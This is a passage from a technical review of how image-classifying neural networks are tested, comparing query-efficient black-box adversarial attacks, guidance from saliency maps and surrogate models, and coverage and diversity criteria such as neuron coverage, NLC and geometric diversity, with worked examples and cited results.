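GuidedRay's advantage is largest when few queries are allowed, as expected from a better start. RayS had no target picture in this test, but starting it in a direction based on one helped only modestly on CIFAR100, so most of GuidedRay's gain comes from trying varied directions. The HopSkipJump figure for CIFAR10 fits its original evaluation, where the median targeted distance after 5,000 queries was 0.028.

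GuidedRay still failed on 60% of ImageNet images, even though a limit of 0.2 lets every value change by 51 brightness levels, which is often plainly visible. With 30 target pictures instead of one, its success rate rose to 77.4%, but Yuan and colleagues didn't give the other attacks this help. On two CIFAR10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, its success rate reached 5.7% after 5,000 queries, compared with at most 1.3% for the other attacks tested. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it did no better than RayS.

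### How the 2018 tree search differs

The 2018 search also needs only labels, but it starts from the original image, where labels are least informative. A play that changes the class at the fourteenth pixel takes fourteen queries. A tester who already had a full list of changes that causes a misclassification could find the same point by binary search in about four queries, provided the class changes only once along the way.

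Starting from the original image makes more sense under the L0 distance that Wicker and colleagues used. Moving an altered image in a straight line towards the original shrinks each change but leaves the same pixels changed, so the L0 distance doesn't fall until some pixels are fully restored. A boundary attack for L0 would have to restore a few pixels at a time and check that the network still misclassifies the image. *SafeCV*'s backtracking setting probably does something similar after the main search.

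HopSkipJump and RayS usually change most of the image, so a tester who cares about a few bright or dark pixels can't simply replace the 2018 search with either of them. The HopSkipJump, RayS and GuidedRay papers did not compare their attacks with the 2018 search, so the number of queries it needs relative to these newer attacks remains unmeasured.

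## Does guidance from image features or other models save queries?

Wicker and colleagues built their search on the idea that a tester who knows which parts of an image matter will find failures sooner. To guide the search, a tester can compute features from the image alone, as SIFT does, or use a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The tester can also limit the search to coarse patterns or use gradients from a surrogate model.

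### When a smaller search is cheaper

For attacks that estimate a gradient from random directions, a short calculation gives the saving. Let d be the number of values in the image and k the number of independent changes that the guided search allows. Let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within those changes. With n random directions, where n is much smaller than k, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about n/d without guidance and s·n/k with it. For an equally good estimate, guidance therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of

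s · d / k

Suppose a salient region covers 20% of the pixels and holds 60% of the gradient's squared length. The factor is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the guided search needs a third as many queries as an unguided one. If the region held only 20% of the squared length, the guided search would save no queries.

Restricting the search also increases the distance to the nearest failure it can reach. If the decision boundary is flat, that distance grows by a factor of 1/√s under L2, or 1.29 when s is 60%. Zheng and colleagues use similar geometry to explain why attacks succeeded less often on smaller versions of ImageNet images. With fewer values to change, an attack may have to move further to reach the boundary.

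### Features and saliency maps

A SIFT map requires no queries and no second network. But SIFT marks what stands out in the image, while s depends on the network under test. To measure what SIFT contributes, a tester would run the same tree search twice, once with the SIFT map and once with a map that weights every pixel equally. The 2018 paper, and later Wu and colleagues, compared whole attacks instead, and DeepGame changed both the features and the search method, so those results can't show whether SIFT saved any queries.

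Saliency maps are specific to a network, and most methods compute them from its gradients, so a black-box tester has to use a surrogate's map instead. *CAMERAS* (2021) confined a white-box gradient attack to the salient regions of an image, with an L∞ limit of 12/255. The changes became much harder to see, and the attack fooled the network as often as before. Changing only the salient regions can therefore be enough to cause a failure, but because the attack was white-box, the result doesn't show whether this saves queries.

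*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) compares an evolutionary search with and without a map that limits where it can change the image. On the one image chosen for the test, the guided search produced an adversarial example with much less noise at every number of generations tried. If both searches used the same population size, they made the same number of queries per generation, so the map made the search more efficient. A test on one image can't show how large the saving usually is.

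A tester who receives confidence scores can also find salient pixels without a saliency map. The local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used no gradients but still ended up changing pixels with high saliency. A map would save such a search only the queries it uses to find those pixels. A map would probably help more in label-only searches that start from the original image, because the tester gets no feedback until the class changes.

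Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compute a saliency map from queries alone in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*. They add noise to many copies of the image, multiply each copy's score by its noise, and average the results to estimate the gradient. With 10,000 noisy copies, the estimate had a cosine of only 0.114 with the true gradient. Adding noise only to random blocks that cover a tenth of the image raised the cosine to 0.385, but each query then tests only a tenth of the pixels. Their proof that blocks reduce the error assumes that each pixel receives noise in as many copies as it would without blocks, which takes ten times as many queries. RayS needed 748 queries on average for a whole untargeted attack on Inception-v3, so computing a 10,000-query map first would use far more queries than it could save there.

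Zhang and colleagues also used saliency maps in attacks that make adversarial examples on a surrogate and then try them on other networks. Maps from estimated gradients gave a success rate 1.4 percentage points higher, on average, than maps from exact gradients. Every attack in the test used some map, so this gain doesn't show whether guidance helps, and the test didn't measure queries to the target. The type of map made a larger difference: switching from the plain gradient to integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the picture, added 8.3 points.

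Their label-only test on Google's Vision service looks like stronger support. With at most 10,000 queries per image and a root-mean-square change of 0.05, their attack fooled the service on 33 of 50 images, while the next best attack fooled it on 17. But the map may not explain the whole difference. For services that return only labels, Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring how far the returned label is from the correct one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. A change from "husky" to "wolf" then counts for less than a change to "teapot", so each answer gives the attack more information than whether the label was right. Separating the two effects would require running the same attack without the map.

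### Starting from a salient patch

Saliency helps more clearly when it is used to choose the starting image. Targeted label-only attacks usually start from a whole picture of the target class. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) instead cuts out the part that makes the picture recognisable, such as a lion's face, and pastes it into the original image.

They find this part with a surrogate's saliency map, which they smooth heavily so that it covers a whole region and is less specific to the surrogate. They take patches from several pictures of the target class and resize and move them at random to make 50 candidate images. They query the target network with these candidates, starting with the one closest to the original, until it returns the target class. This usually takes no more than ten queries.

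The patch helps because the starting image is closer to the original and most of its pixels already match. Diehl and colleagues used a version of the Boundary Attack that concentrates on pixels that differ, so a patch covering 5% of a 299×299 image leaves about 13,400 values to adjust instead of 268,203.

The test of this idea used 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the target. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within each number of queries. These counts include the queries used to choose the starting point.

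| Starting image | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest picture of the target class | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Salient patch | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Salient patch, attack retuned | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing only the starting point cut the median number of queries by 72%. This is good evidence that the pasted patches save queries, but not that saliency is the best way to choose them. Diehl and colleagues note that any other method of cutting up an image could replace the saliency map, and they didn't compare saliency-based patches with patches cut at random.

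Part of the saving also comes from a loose definition of success. The attack could stop at an L2 distance of 25.89, which is enough to change every value in a 29×29-pixel patch by half the brightness scale. Some pasted images met this limit before any refinement, including one of a snake that took a single query. Diehl and colleagues concede that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't count as adversarial. A tester looking for faults would have to discard such results.

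Diehl and colleagues' use of saliency also differs from Wicker and colleagues' 2018 idea because it looks for important content in pictures of another class rather than important places in the original image. Their method therefore doesn't carry over directly to untargeted tests, which have no target class to copy from.

### Coarse patterns

A low-frequency change varies slowly across the image, while a high-frequency change varies from pixel to pixel. An attack that changes all the pixels in each 4×4 block by the same amount has a sixteenth as many values to choose. If coarse patterns hold 25% of the gradient's squared length, this attack needs a quarter of the queries by the formula above, but the nearest failure is then twice as far away. ZOO's move from coarse to fine patterns saved queries on the bagel photograph, but this result again comes from a single image.

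Coarse patterns should help more on some networks than on others. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary networks respond fairly evenly to most frequencies but very little to the lowest ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples respond mainly to frequencies that have little effect on ordinary networks. By the formula, coarse patterns would then save few queries on ordinary networks and more on adversarially trained ones. But the formula describes attacks that take small steps along an estimated gradient, and some of the best attacks work differently.

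Square Attack is an example, and the main evidence against the 2018 idea. Its squares are coarse patterns, but it places them without information about where the object is. Zheng and colleagues still rank it best among the random searches that use scores. In untargeted tests on Inception-v3, Suya and colleagues found that its random starting pattern fooled the network on the first query for about 35% of images, so guidance could not have saved queries on those images. Guidance could help more in targeted tests and on networks that resist simple noise.

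### Gradients from a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient can be useful even when it points in quite a different direction from the target's. If the cosine between the two is 0.1, they are 84 degrees apart. Getting an equally good estimate from random directions on a 299×299 image would take about 2,700 directions (0.1² × 268,203), or about 5,400 queries to the target at two per direction, while computing the surrogate's gradient takes none. This weakens Wicker and colleagues' case against following gradients, because with so many dimensions even an almost perpendicular gradient can save thousands of queries.

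If the boundary were flat, an attack that followed only this gradient would have to go ten times as far to reach it. Hybrid attacks therefore combine surrogates with queries to the target. P-RGF, for example, draws random test directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient and uses the target's scores to correct the gradient estimate.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the same idea to label-only attacks that search for the direction with the shortest distance to the decision boundary. It combines gradients from one or more surrogates with random directions, and estimates the part of the true gradient that lies in the space they span. On a 224×224 image, an estimate from 100 random directions alone has an average cosine of at most about 0.026 with the true gradient. Adding a surrogate gradient whose cosine is 0.1 raises this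 to about 0.103, and adding a second with the same cosine, at right angles to the first, raises it to about 0.144. The paper reports better results than 11 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR10, with slightly more queries per estimate.

A simpler use of surrogates can save even more queries. In Hybrid-Square, Suya and colleagues made adversarial examples on four surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples failed. It succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone. An average that low implies that the surrogates' examples worked on about 95% of the images, assuming the rest were of average difficulty. ODS-RGF, which uses the same surrogates to choose test directions, needed 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7%. Most of the saving therefore came from trying the surrogates' adversarial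 examples first.

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues also found that the score-based attacks needing the fewest queries used surrogates, with MCG first and P-RGF close behind. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, ranked first among label-only attacks. But at the extremes of the allowed distance, surrogates made no difference to how many images an attack could break. MCG succeeded on 31% of images at an L∞ limit of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255, the same rates as Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

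### What a surrogate costs

These savings depend on already having a suitable surrogate. Suya and colleagues used public networks trained on ImageNet, the same dataset as their targets. They warn that attacks can do much worse when the surrogate's and target's training data have little in common, and that few researchers have studied testers with plenty of data from a different source. Someone testing a network for its owner may be better placed than an outside attacker, because the owner can share training data without sharing the weights.

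Zheng and colleagues found that a surrogate's training method mattered more than its architecture. Adversarial examples carried over well between ConvNeXt and Swin networks, although ConvNeXt uses convolutional filters and Swin is a type of transformer. Very few carried over between ordinary networks and hardened ones, which are trained to resist attacks. For a hardened ResNet-50, a hardened ConvNeXt was a better surrogate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

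Feedback from the target can make up for some of this mismatch. Against defended networks, MCG still had the highest success rate of the score-based attacks, only 10% to 15% lower than on an ordinary ResNet-50. Among the label-only attacks, however, RayS and SignFlip did best, and both are random searches that don't use a surrogate. Their success rates were above 70%.

Building a surrogate from the target's answers can take more queries than it saves. According to Suya and colleagues, one method for copying a CIFAR10 network without its training data takes at least 4 million queries. Square Attack averaged 147 queries per image in Krone and colleagues' CIFAR10 test, so even a perfect copy would reduce the total number of queries only after about 27,000 images. Papernot and colleagues used only 6,400 queries with their hand-drawn digits, but Suya and colleagues report that this kind of copying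 fails on complex images.

Surrogates also take computing time. An attack usually fools its surrogates almost at once, but Suya and colleagues found that running the attack longer often produces examples that work better on the target. Longer runs raised one attack's targeted success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against a hardened network, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, while the results on the surrogates kept improving. A tester therefore can't decide when to stop from the surrogate results alone.

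### Changing the order or closing off the search

Guidance can set the order in which a search tries changes, or it can rule some changes out. The 2018 feature map affects only the order, since every pixel keeps some chance of selection. Hybrid-Square can also still run the full search, because it falls back on Square Attack when the examples from its surrogate models fail. If the guidance is poor, these methods waste queries but can still find the failure later.

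A strict saliency mask can cause a search to miss failures. When Zheng and colleagues visualised successful attacks, the network's attention had moved from the parts that identify the object to trivial areas of the image. A mask drawn around the object could exclude the area that misleads the network. An attacker who needs only one failure may accept that risk for a faster search. But if a tester finds no failures inside a mask that covers 20% of the image, changes to the other 80% remain untested. Part of the query budget should therefore go to an unguided search of the images on which the guided search found nothing.

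## Do coverage criteria show when a network has been tested enough?

A tester who has stopped finding failures still needs to know how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, software engineers measure this with coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run, so low coverage is a good reason to write more tests. The simplest version counts lines, and stricter ones count branches or whole paths through the program.

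Line coverage is useless for judging whether a neural network has been tested enough. Huang's lecture slides, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, show the program for a single neuron, one of the units in a network. The program adds up the neuron's weighted inputs, sets the output to zero, and then replaces the zero with the sum if the sum is positive. The same few lines run for every neuron and every image, because what the network has learned is in its weights. Almost any image makes at least one sum positive, so a single test usually runs all the lines, however bad the network is.

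Coverage criteria for neural networks usually measure the outputs of neurons inside the network, so most of them need access to its internals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers published since October 2017 and found that only 12.7% of the proposed criteria were black-box. It classifies another 73.4% as "gray-box" because they need no weights or gradients, but these criteria still need the neurons' outputs, which a tester limited to queries cannot see.

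### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as activated if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons. One test activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four, so coverage is 75%. A third test that activates neurons 1 and 3 leaves coverage at 75%, even though no earlier test activated those two together. Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the network classified the images correctly.

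Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the neuron coverage of the same 10,000 CIFAR10 test images on several networks.

| Network | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
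| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 90.2% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 83.8% | 20.4% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the test set activates almost all the neurons in both ResNets. At 0.9, it activates fewer than half the neurons in one and about a fifth in the other. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" is therefore meaningless without a threshold, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to another.

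DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the single threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images. Its k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share of them that the tests reach. If a neuron's training range is 0 to 10 and k = 5, test outputs of 1.2, 1.7 and 7.5 fall into the first and fourth sections, so coverage for this neuron is 40%.

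Boundary coverage instead counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its range and one above, and an output outside the range covers one of them. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper region. Both criteria favour images unlike the training data, so pictures of pure noise might score well.

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In the four-neuron example, suppose the outputs are (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) for the first test and (0, 0.7, 0.8, 0) for the second. With k = 1, only neurons 1 and 3 count, so top-1 coverage is 50%, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 is still 75%.

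With DeepGauge, the tester still has to choose k, the number of sections per neuron. On ResNet-50, Li and colleagues got a k-multisection coverage of 99.5% with k = 10 and 57.7% with k = 10,000. By definition, each image reaches at most one section per neuron, so 1,000 images can cover at most 10% of 10,000 sections, however well the tester chose them.

### Pairs of neurons, surprise and spread

Huang objects that 100% neuron coverage is too easy to reach. In 2018, he, Sun and Kroening proposed stricter criteria modelled on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard from aviation software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

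Suppose a program takes an action if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, try each condition both ways. But they don't show that b = 0 affects the outcome, because all three conditions change at once. To show that, a tester needs two tests that differ only in whether b = 0, with a > 3 false and c ≠ 4 true in both. The program then takes the action only in the test where b = 0.

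In the version for networks, the neurons of one layer are the conditions and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. The basic criterion, sign-sign cover, requires two tests for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Between the two tests, both neurons must switch on or off while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays as it was. The two tests in the four-neuron example cover no such pair because neurons 1 and 3 both switch. Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in a neuron's output.

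Two layers of 100 neurons already have 10,000 pairs, and two unrelated photographs will usually differ in far more than one neuron. Testers therefore have to construct suitable images. DeepConcolic, a tool that Sun, Huang and colleagues built for this purpose, picks an inactive neuron that is close to switching on, for example one with a sum of −1 rather than −100. It then fixes which earlier neurons are on and which are off. With that pattern fixed, the network up to this neuron is a linear function, so a standard solver can find the smallest change to the image that switches the neuron on. According to Huang, DeepConcolic reached about 97% to 98% coverage on MNIST, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore.

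Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, compares each test with the training data. It records the outputs of many neurons for an image and measures how far they are from the outputs for the training images. The greater the distance, the more surprising the image. Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise values into equal buckets and counts how many the tests fill. With four buckets between 0 and 2, images with surprise values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 fill two buckets, or 50%. A good test set should therefore include images ranging from familiar to very unfamiliar, although the tester has to choose the upper limit of the surprise values.

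NLC (short for "NeuraL Coverage") does away with thresholds and buckets. Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GuidedRay, presented it in 2023. It measures how widely the outputs of each layer spread over the test set, using the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons, the formula is:

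NLC(l) = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The terms where i = j are the variances. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests produce the outputs (1, 1) and (3, 5). The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 2. The absolute values add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, so the layer's NLC is 9/4 = 2.25. The network's total is the sum of its layers' NLCs.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

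Designers of coverage criteria have often tested them by adding adversarial examples to a test set and checking that coverage rises. Guo and colleagues list nine studies that added misclassified inputs in this way. This check is weak because, under most criteria, adding images of any kind raises coverage or leaves it unchanged. A better design keeps the test set the same size and replaces more and more of the ordinary images with misclassified ones. Guo and colleagues list five studies that did this.

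Zenan Li and colleagues raised the main objection in 2019, when they found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the misclassification rate on natural images. High-coverage test sets had exposed many failures in earlier studies largely because the test generators were designed to produce adversarial examples.

Later studies mostly agree about the older criteria, but surprise coverage does somewhat better. Ming Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. They found that surprise coverage rose with the share of failures, while coverage based on neuron outputs did not. Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared coverage with how often the network's answer changed after a harmless transformation of the image. Some criteria correlated with these failures, but the correlations weren't consistent across datasets,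 transformations and test set sizes.

The most recent evidence comes from language models, so it applies to image classifiers only by analogy. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer models. It compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that had harmless noise, a control that the early studies lacked. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage, so most of the increase from adversarial examples comes from their being new to the network.

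The analogy with software fails because an adversarial example may activate exactly the same neurons as the original image. Suppose the first image in the four-neuron example activates neurons 1 and 2. A slightly altered copy can activate the same two at slightly different strengths and still be misclassified. Neuron coverage stays at 75%, so a tester who kept only the images that raise coverage would discard the misclassified copy.

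Even meeting a much stricter criterion would not show that a network has been tested enough. Huang describes one from the 2018 feature-guided paper, safety coverage, which requires at least one test for every pattern of neurons switched on and off. A network can have more than 2^10,000 such patterns, so no one could test them all. Within one pattern the network is linear, but its predicted class can still change, so a single correct answer is little evidence that the network classifies the other images with that pattern correctly. A verifier has to analyse all the images in each pattern.

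Coverage therefore can't serve as a stopping rule. No study in Guo and colleagues' survey identifies a level of coverage above which few failures remain, and the critical studies give little reason to expect one. Low coverage can still be a sign that a test set is narrow. Ming Yan and colleagues found that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise with the number of classes in a test set, mainly when there are few classes. For the language models, Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked the spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between classes in 30. But a tester with labelled images can simply count the classes, which takes less work and needs no access to the network.

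### The dispute over NLC

NLC's designers accepted much of the criticism of earlier criteria, and their own experiments added to it. They took 1,000 test images and added adversarial noise too weak to change the network's predictions. They argued that this set should have lower coverage than the full test set because it contained no new failures and was a tenth the size. Of the criteria they compared, only NLC gave it lower coverage. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the unusual noise and not to failures.

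They also compared the full test set with two sets of noisy copies of just 100 images, one containing 10,000 copies and the other 100,000. In their view, the full set should score highest, followed by the larger noisy set and then the smaller one. They meant these expected rankings to settle which criterion best measures the quality of a test set.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Kim and Yoo had helped design surprise adequacy, a competing criterion, but readers can check the paper's main objections by hand.

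Coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, but NLC's formula allows it to. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance of those outputs is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any new tests that would lower the value.

With that rule, the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, they raise the variance to 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100 and the program leaves out the other two. Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The highest and lowest NLC values differed by 0.8% to 4.2% of the highest value on CIFAR10, and by 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet.

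NLC also has no maximum, so no value shows that testing is complete. The formula simply adds up values from layers with very different output ranges, so the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total on every network tested, even though NLC's designers describe it as a layer-by-layer measure. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately.

Their proposed replacement for the sum inside each layer, the determinant of the covariance matrix, is less convincing. It measures the volume that the outputs occupy. In the two-neuron example, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, because two points always lie on a line and have no area. The determinant is also zero in any layer that has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or in which a single neuron never changes its output. Many layers of a large network would therefore score zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the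 determinant takes more computation and would leave NLC's other problems unsolved, but they don't mention the zero scores.

They also dispute the expectation that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than a broad set of ordinary images. A test set full of failures can be narrow, just as a single test that crashes a program may run very few of its lines. This objection also applies to many of the studies that criticise coverage, because they also evaluate it by whether it rises with the number of failures.

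Kim and colleagues' experimental counterexamples are weaker than their argument. To test whether weak adversarial noise makes a test set worse, they used 101 versions of a CIFAR10 network with deliberately introduced faults, such as mistakes in training. The original test set exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the noisy set exposed 46, a difference that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues also built the noisy set from the original test set without stating its size, whereas NLC's designers had used only 1,000 images.

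For the ranking by diversity, Kim and colleagues found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same average distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set. By another measure, which groups similar images into clusters, 40 images were as diverse as all 10,000. These results show, as they intended, that "diverse" has no single meaning. A measure that gives 40 images the same score as 10,000 would also be a poor guide to when testing is complete.

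They accept that a tester could still use NLC to guide the generation of new tests, and they describe its creators' experiment on this as properly designed. NLC doesn't need a maximum value for this purpose, because it only has to identify images worth altering further.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

The usual method is coverage-guided fuzzing. In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs. The tester starts with a pool of correctly classified images, called seeds. The fuzzing program picks a seed and alters it, for example by rotating it, blurring it or changing its brightness. It then runs the network on the altered image and records the predicted class and the neurons' outputs. If the class has changed, the program reports a failure. If coverage has risen, it adds the altered image to the pool for further alteration.

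In the four-neuron example, an altered image that activates neuron 4 raises coverage from 75% to 100%, so the program keeps it even if the network classifies it correctly. Repeated changes in unfamiliar directions are meant to lead eventually to failures that random changes to the original seeds would miss.

Fuzzers differ in how they choose seeds and how they alter them. DeepHunter more often chooses seeds it has used less, and limits both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change so that the image keeps its meaning. TensorFuzz keeps an image if its neuron outputs are far enough from all those already recorded. DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose first a region of the image and then a change to make there. This is similar to the 2018 game, but the reward comes from increased coverage instead of the distance to a failure.

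DeepXplore runs several networks on the same image. Instead of changing the image at random, it uses the networks' gradients to look for changes that both make one network disagree with the rest and activate neurons that no test has activated yet. A disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image.

To find out whether coverage guidance helps, a tester has to run the same generator with and without it, which is rarely done. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that count the inputs or failures a generator produced, but only eight that examine the effect of coverage guidance. The others can't separate the benefit of coverage guidance from that of the image changes or the gradients.

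In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined neuron coverage as a guide for generating tests. They added a term to the Carlini-Wagner attack that pushed neuron outputs away from their original values. They then measured the number of failures, whether the images still looked natural, and whether the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada's team showed that raising neuron coverage can make images less natural and that coverage can correlate negatively with finding faults.

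Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within a fixed distance of the original image. Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with more datasets and networks. The gradient attacks found more failures. These studies compare whole methods, so they don't prove that coverage contributed nothing. But a tester who can read a network's activations can usually compute its gradients too, and would do better to try a gradient attack first.

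Failure counts can also overstate how well a generator works. Riccio and Tonella (2023) found that generators often alter an image so much that its original label no longer applies, so the network's new answer may not be wrong. Another study in Guo and colleagues' survey found that many reported failures are redundant because they come from the same few transformations. For example, a thousand failures caused by one change in brightness may all result from a single weakness.

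Ren and colleagues report that, on language models, guidance from criteria based on single neurons increased the number of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to their abstract, or 3.35% according to their introduction. Either gain is modest, given that the method requires recording the output of every neuron in a large model. Coverage guidance may still be worthwhile when a tester wants varied failures, not just many, but the evidence doesn't support using it as the main way to look for adversarial examples.

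### Coverage as a measure of robustness

There is little reason to expect coverage to also reflect how well a network resists small changes to its input, although some researchers hoped it would. Coverage describes the activity that a set of tests produced inside a network, while robustness is a property of the network itself. A fragile network and a resistant one can both have 90% neuron coverage on the same images.

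Dong and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with two measures of robustness, the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and the CLEVER score estimates how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. Guo and colleagues report that the correlations were weak.

Shenao Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images that had raised coverage and found that robustness didn't necessarily improve. Yang and colleagues also found that the quality of networks didn't improve as coverage rose. When they retrained a network on the failures from a coverage-guided generator, it remained vulnerable to those from a gradient attack. Retraining on the gradient attack's failures likewise left the network vulnerable to the generator's. A tester who wants to know how robust a network is should therefore measure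 its accuracy under several kinds of attack, whatever coverage the tests have reached.

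## Can the quality of a test set be measured without looking inside the network?

A tester who can only send queries to the network can't compute most coverage criteria, but still has to choose test images. Suppose a company has 50,000 unlabelled photographs from cameras already in use. Running them through the network may cost little, but the tester can't confirm which answers are wrong until a person labels the images. If the budget pays for 500 labels, the tester has to decide which 500 images to label and whether they are varied enough to represent the rest.

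Research on this problem mostly looks for ordinary images that the network gets wrong, or for realistic new ones, and less for adversarial examples.

### Diversity as a volume

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, score a set of images without running the network under test at all. They argue that its outputs are a poor guide when the network is inaccurate. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into 512 numbers that respond to things like shapes and colours. These numbers form the image's feature vector. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, they compute the set's geometric diversity:

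G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

Each row of V is one image's feature vector, so V · Vᵀ is a table comparing every pair of images. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the feature vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. It rises from 0.19 for two similar images with a cosine of 0.9 to 0.99 for two dissimilar ones with a cosine of 0.1.

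Adding a third image to the similar pair, at a cosine of 0.1 to both, gives a score of 0.188. Three images that all have cosines of 0.1 with one another score 0.972. A single near-duplicate therefore keeps the set's score low, and an exact duplicate makes it zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero if the set has more images than features, so for a set of 1,000 images the tester has to use an earlier layer of VGG-16 that has more features.

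Geometric diversity can rank two sets of the same size, but it can't show whether a set is varied enough. Each new image multiplies the score by the squared distance between its vector and the space spanned by the earlier images' vectors. If all vectors have length 1, that distance is at most 1, so even a very unusual image can't raise the score. Longer vectors can raise it, but then the score partly reflects their length.

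Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked that geometric diversity reflects variety by starting with sets of 100 images from a single class and replacing some of them to add one class at a time, up to ten. The score rose at every step. A simpler score, based on the standard deviation of each feature, rose less steadily. They dropped a third score, based on how well the set can be compressed, because it hardly changed and took about an hour to compute for 100 images.

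### Counting faults instead of failures

Many failures can share one cause, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults, which they defined as groups of similar failures. They collected the images that a network misclassified in its training and test sets and added each image's true class and predicted class to its 512 features. They then reduced these 514 numbers to fewer dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. They counted each cluster as one fault.

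They did this for six pairings of a network with a dataset and found between 85 and 187 faults in each. LeNet-5, a small digit network, misclassified 1,215 of the MNIST test images, and its failures formed 85 clusters. There are 90 ways to mistake one of the ten digits for another, so some of these faults may be little more than common confusions, such as 4s taken for 9s. The count also left out 58 of the misclassified images because they belonged to no cluster, and it could miss a rare but dangerous failure for the same reason.

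Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether the images in a cluster are misclassified for the same reason. For each of the ten largest clusters on two CIFAR10 networks, they added 85% of the cluster to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original networks had misclassified all these images. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This suggests that the images in a cluster share something a network can learn. Some of the improvement may come from retraining alone, since a retrained network often changes its answer on borderline images. Retraining a network without any of the clusters would show how much.

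### Do diverse sets find more faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of the six pairings. In each of these 30 settings, they tested whether sets with higher scores also contained more faults. The table shows how often they found a statistically significant positive correlation.

| Measure | Settings with a significant correlation, out of 30 |
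|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
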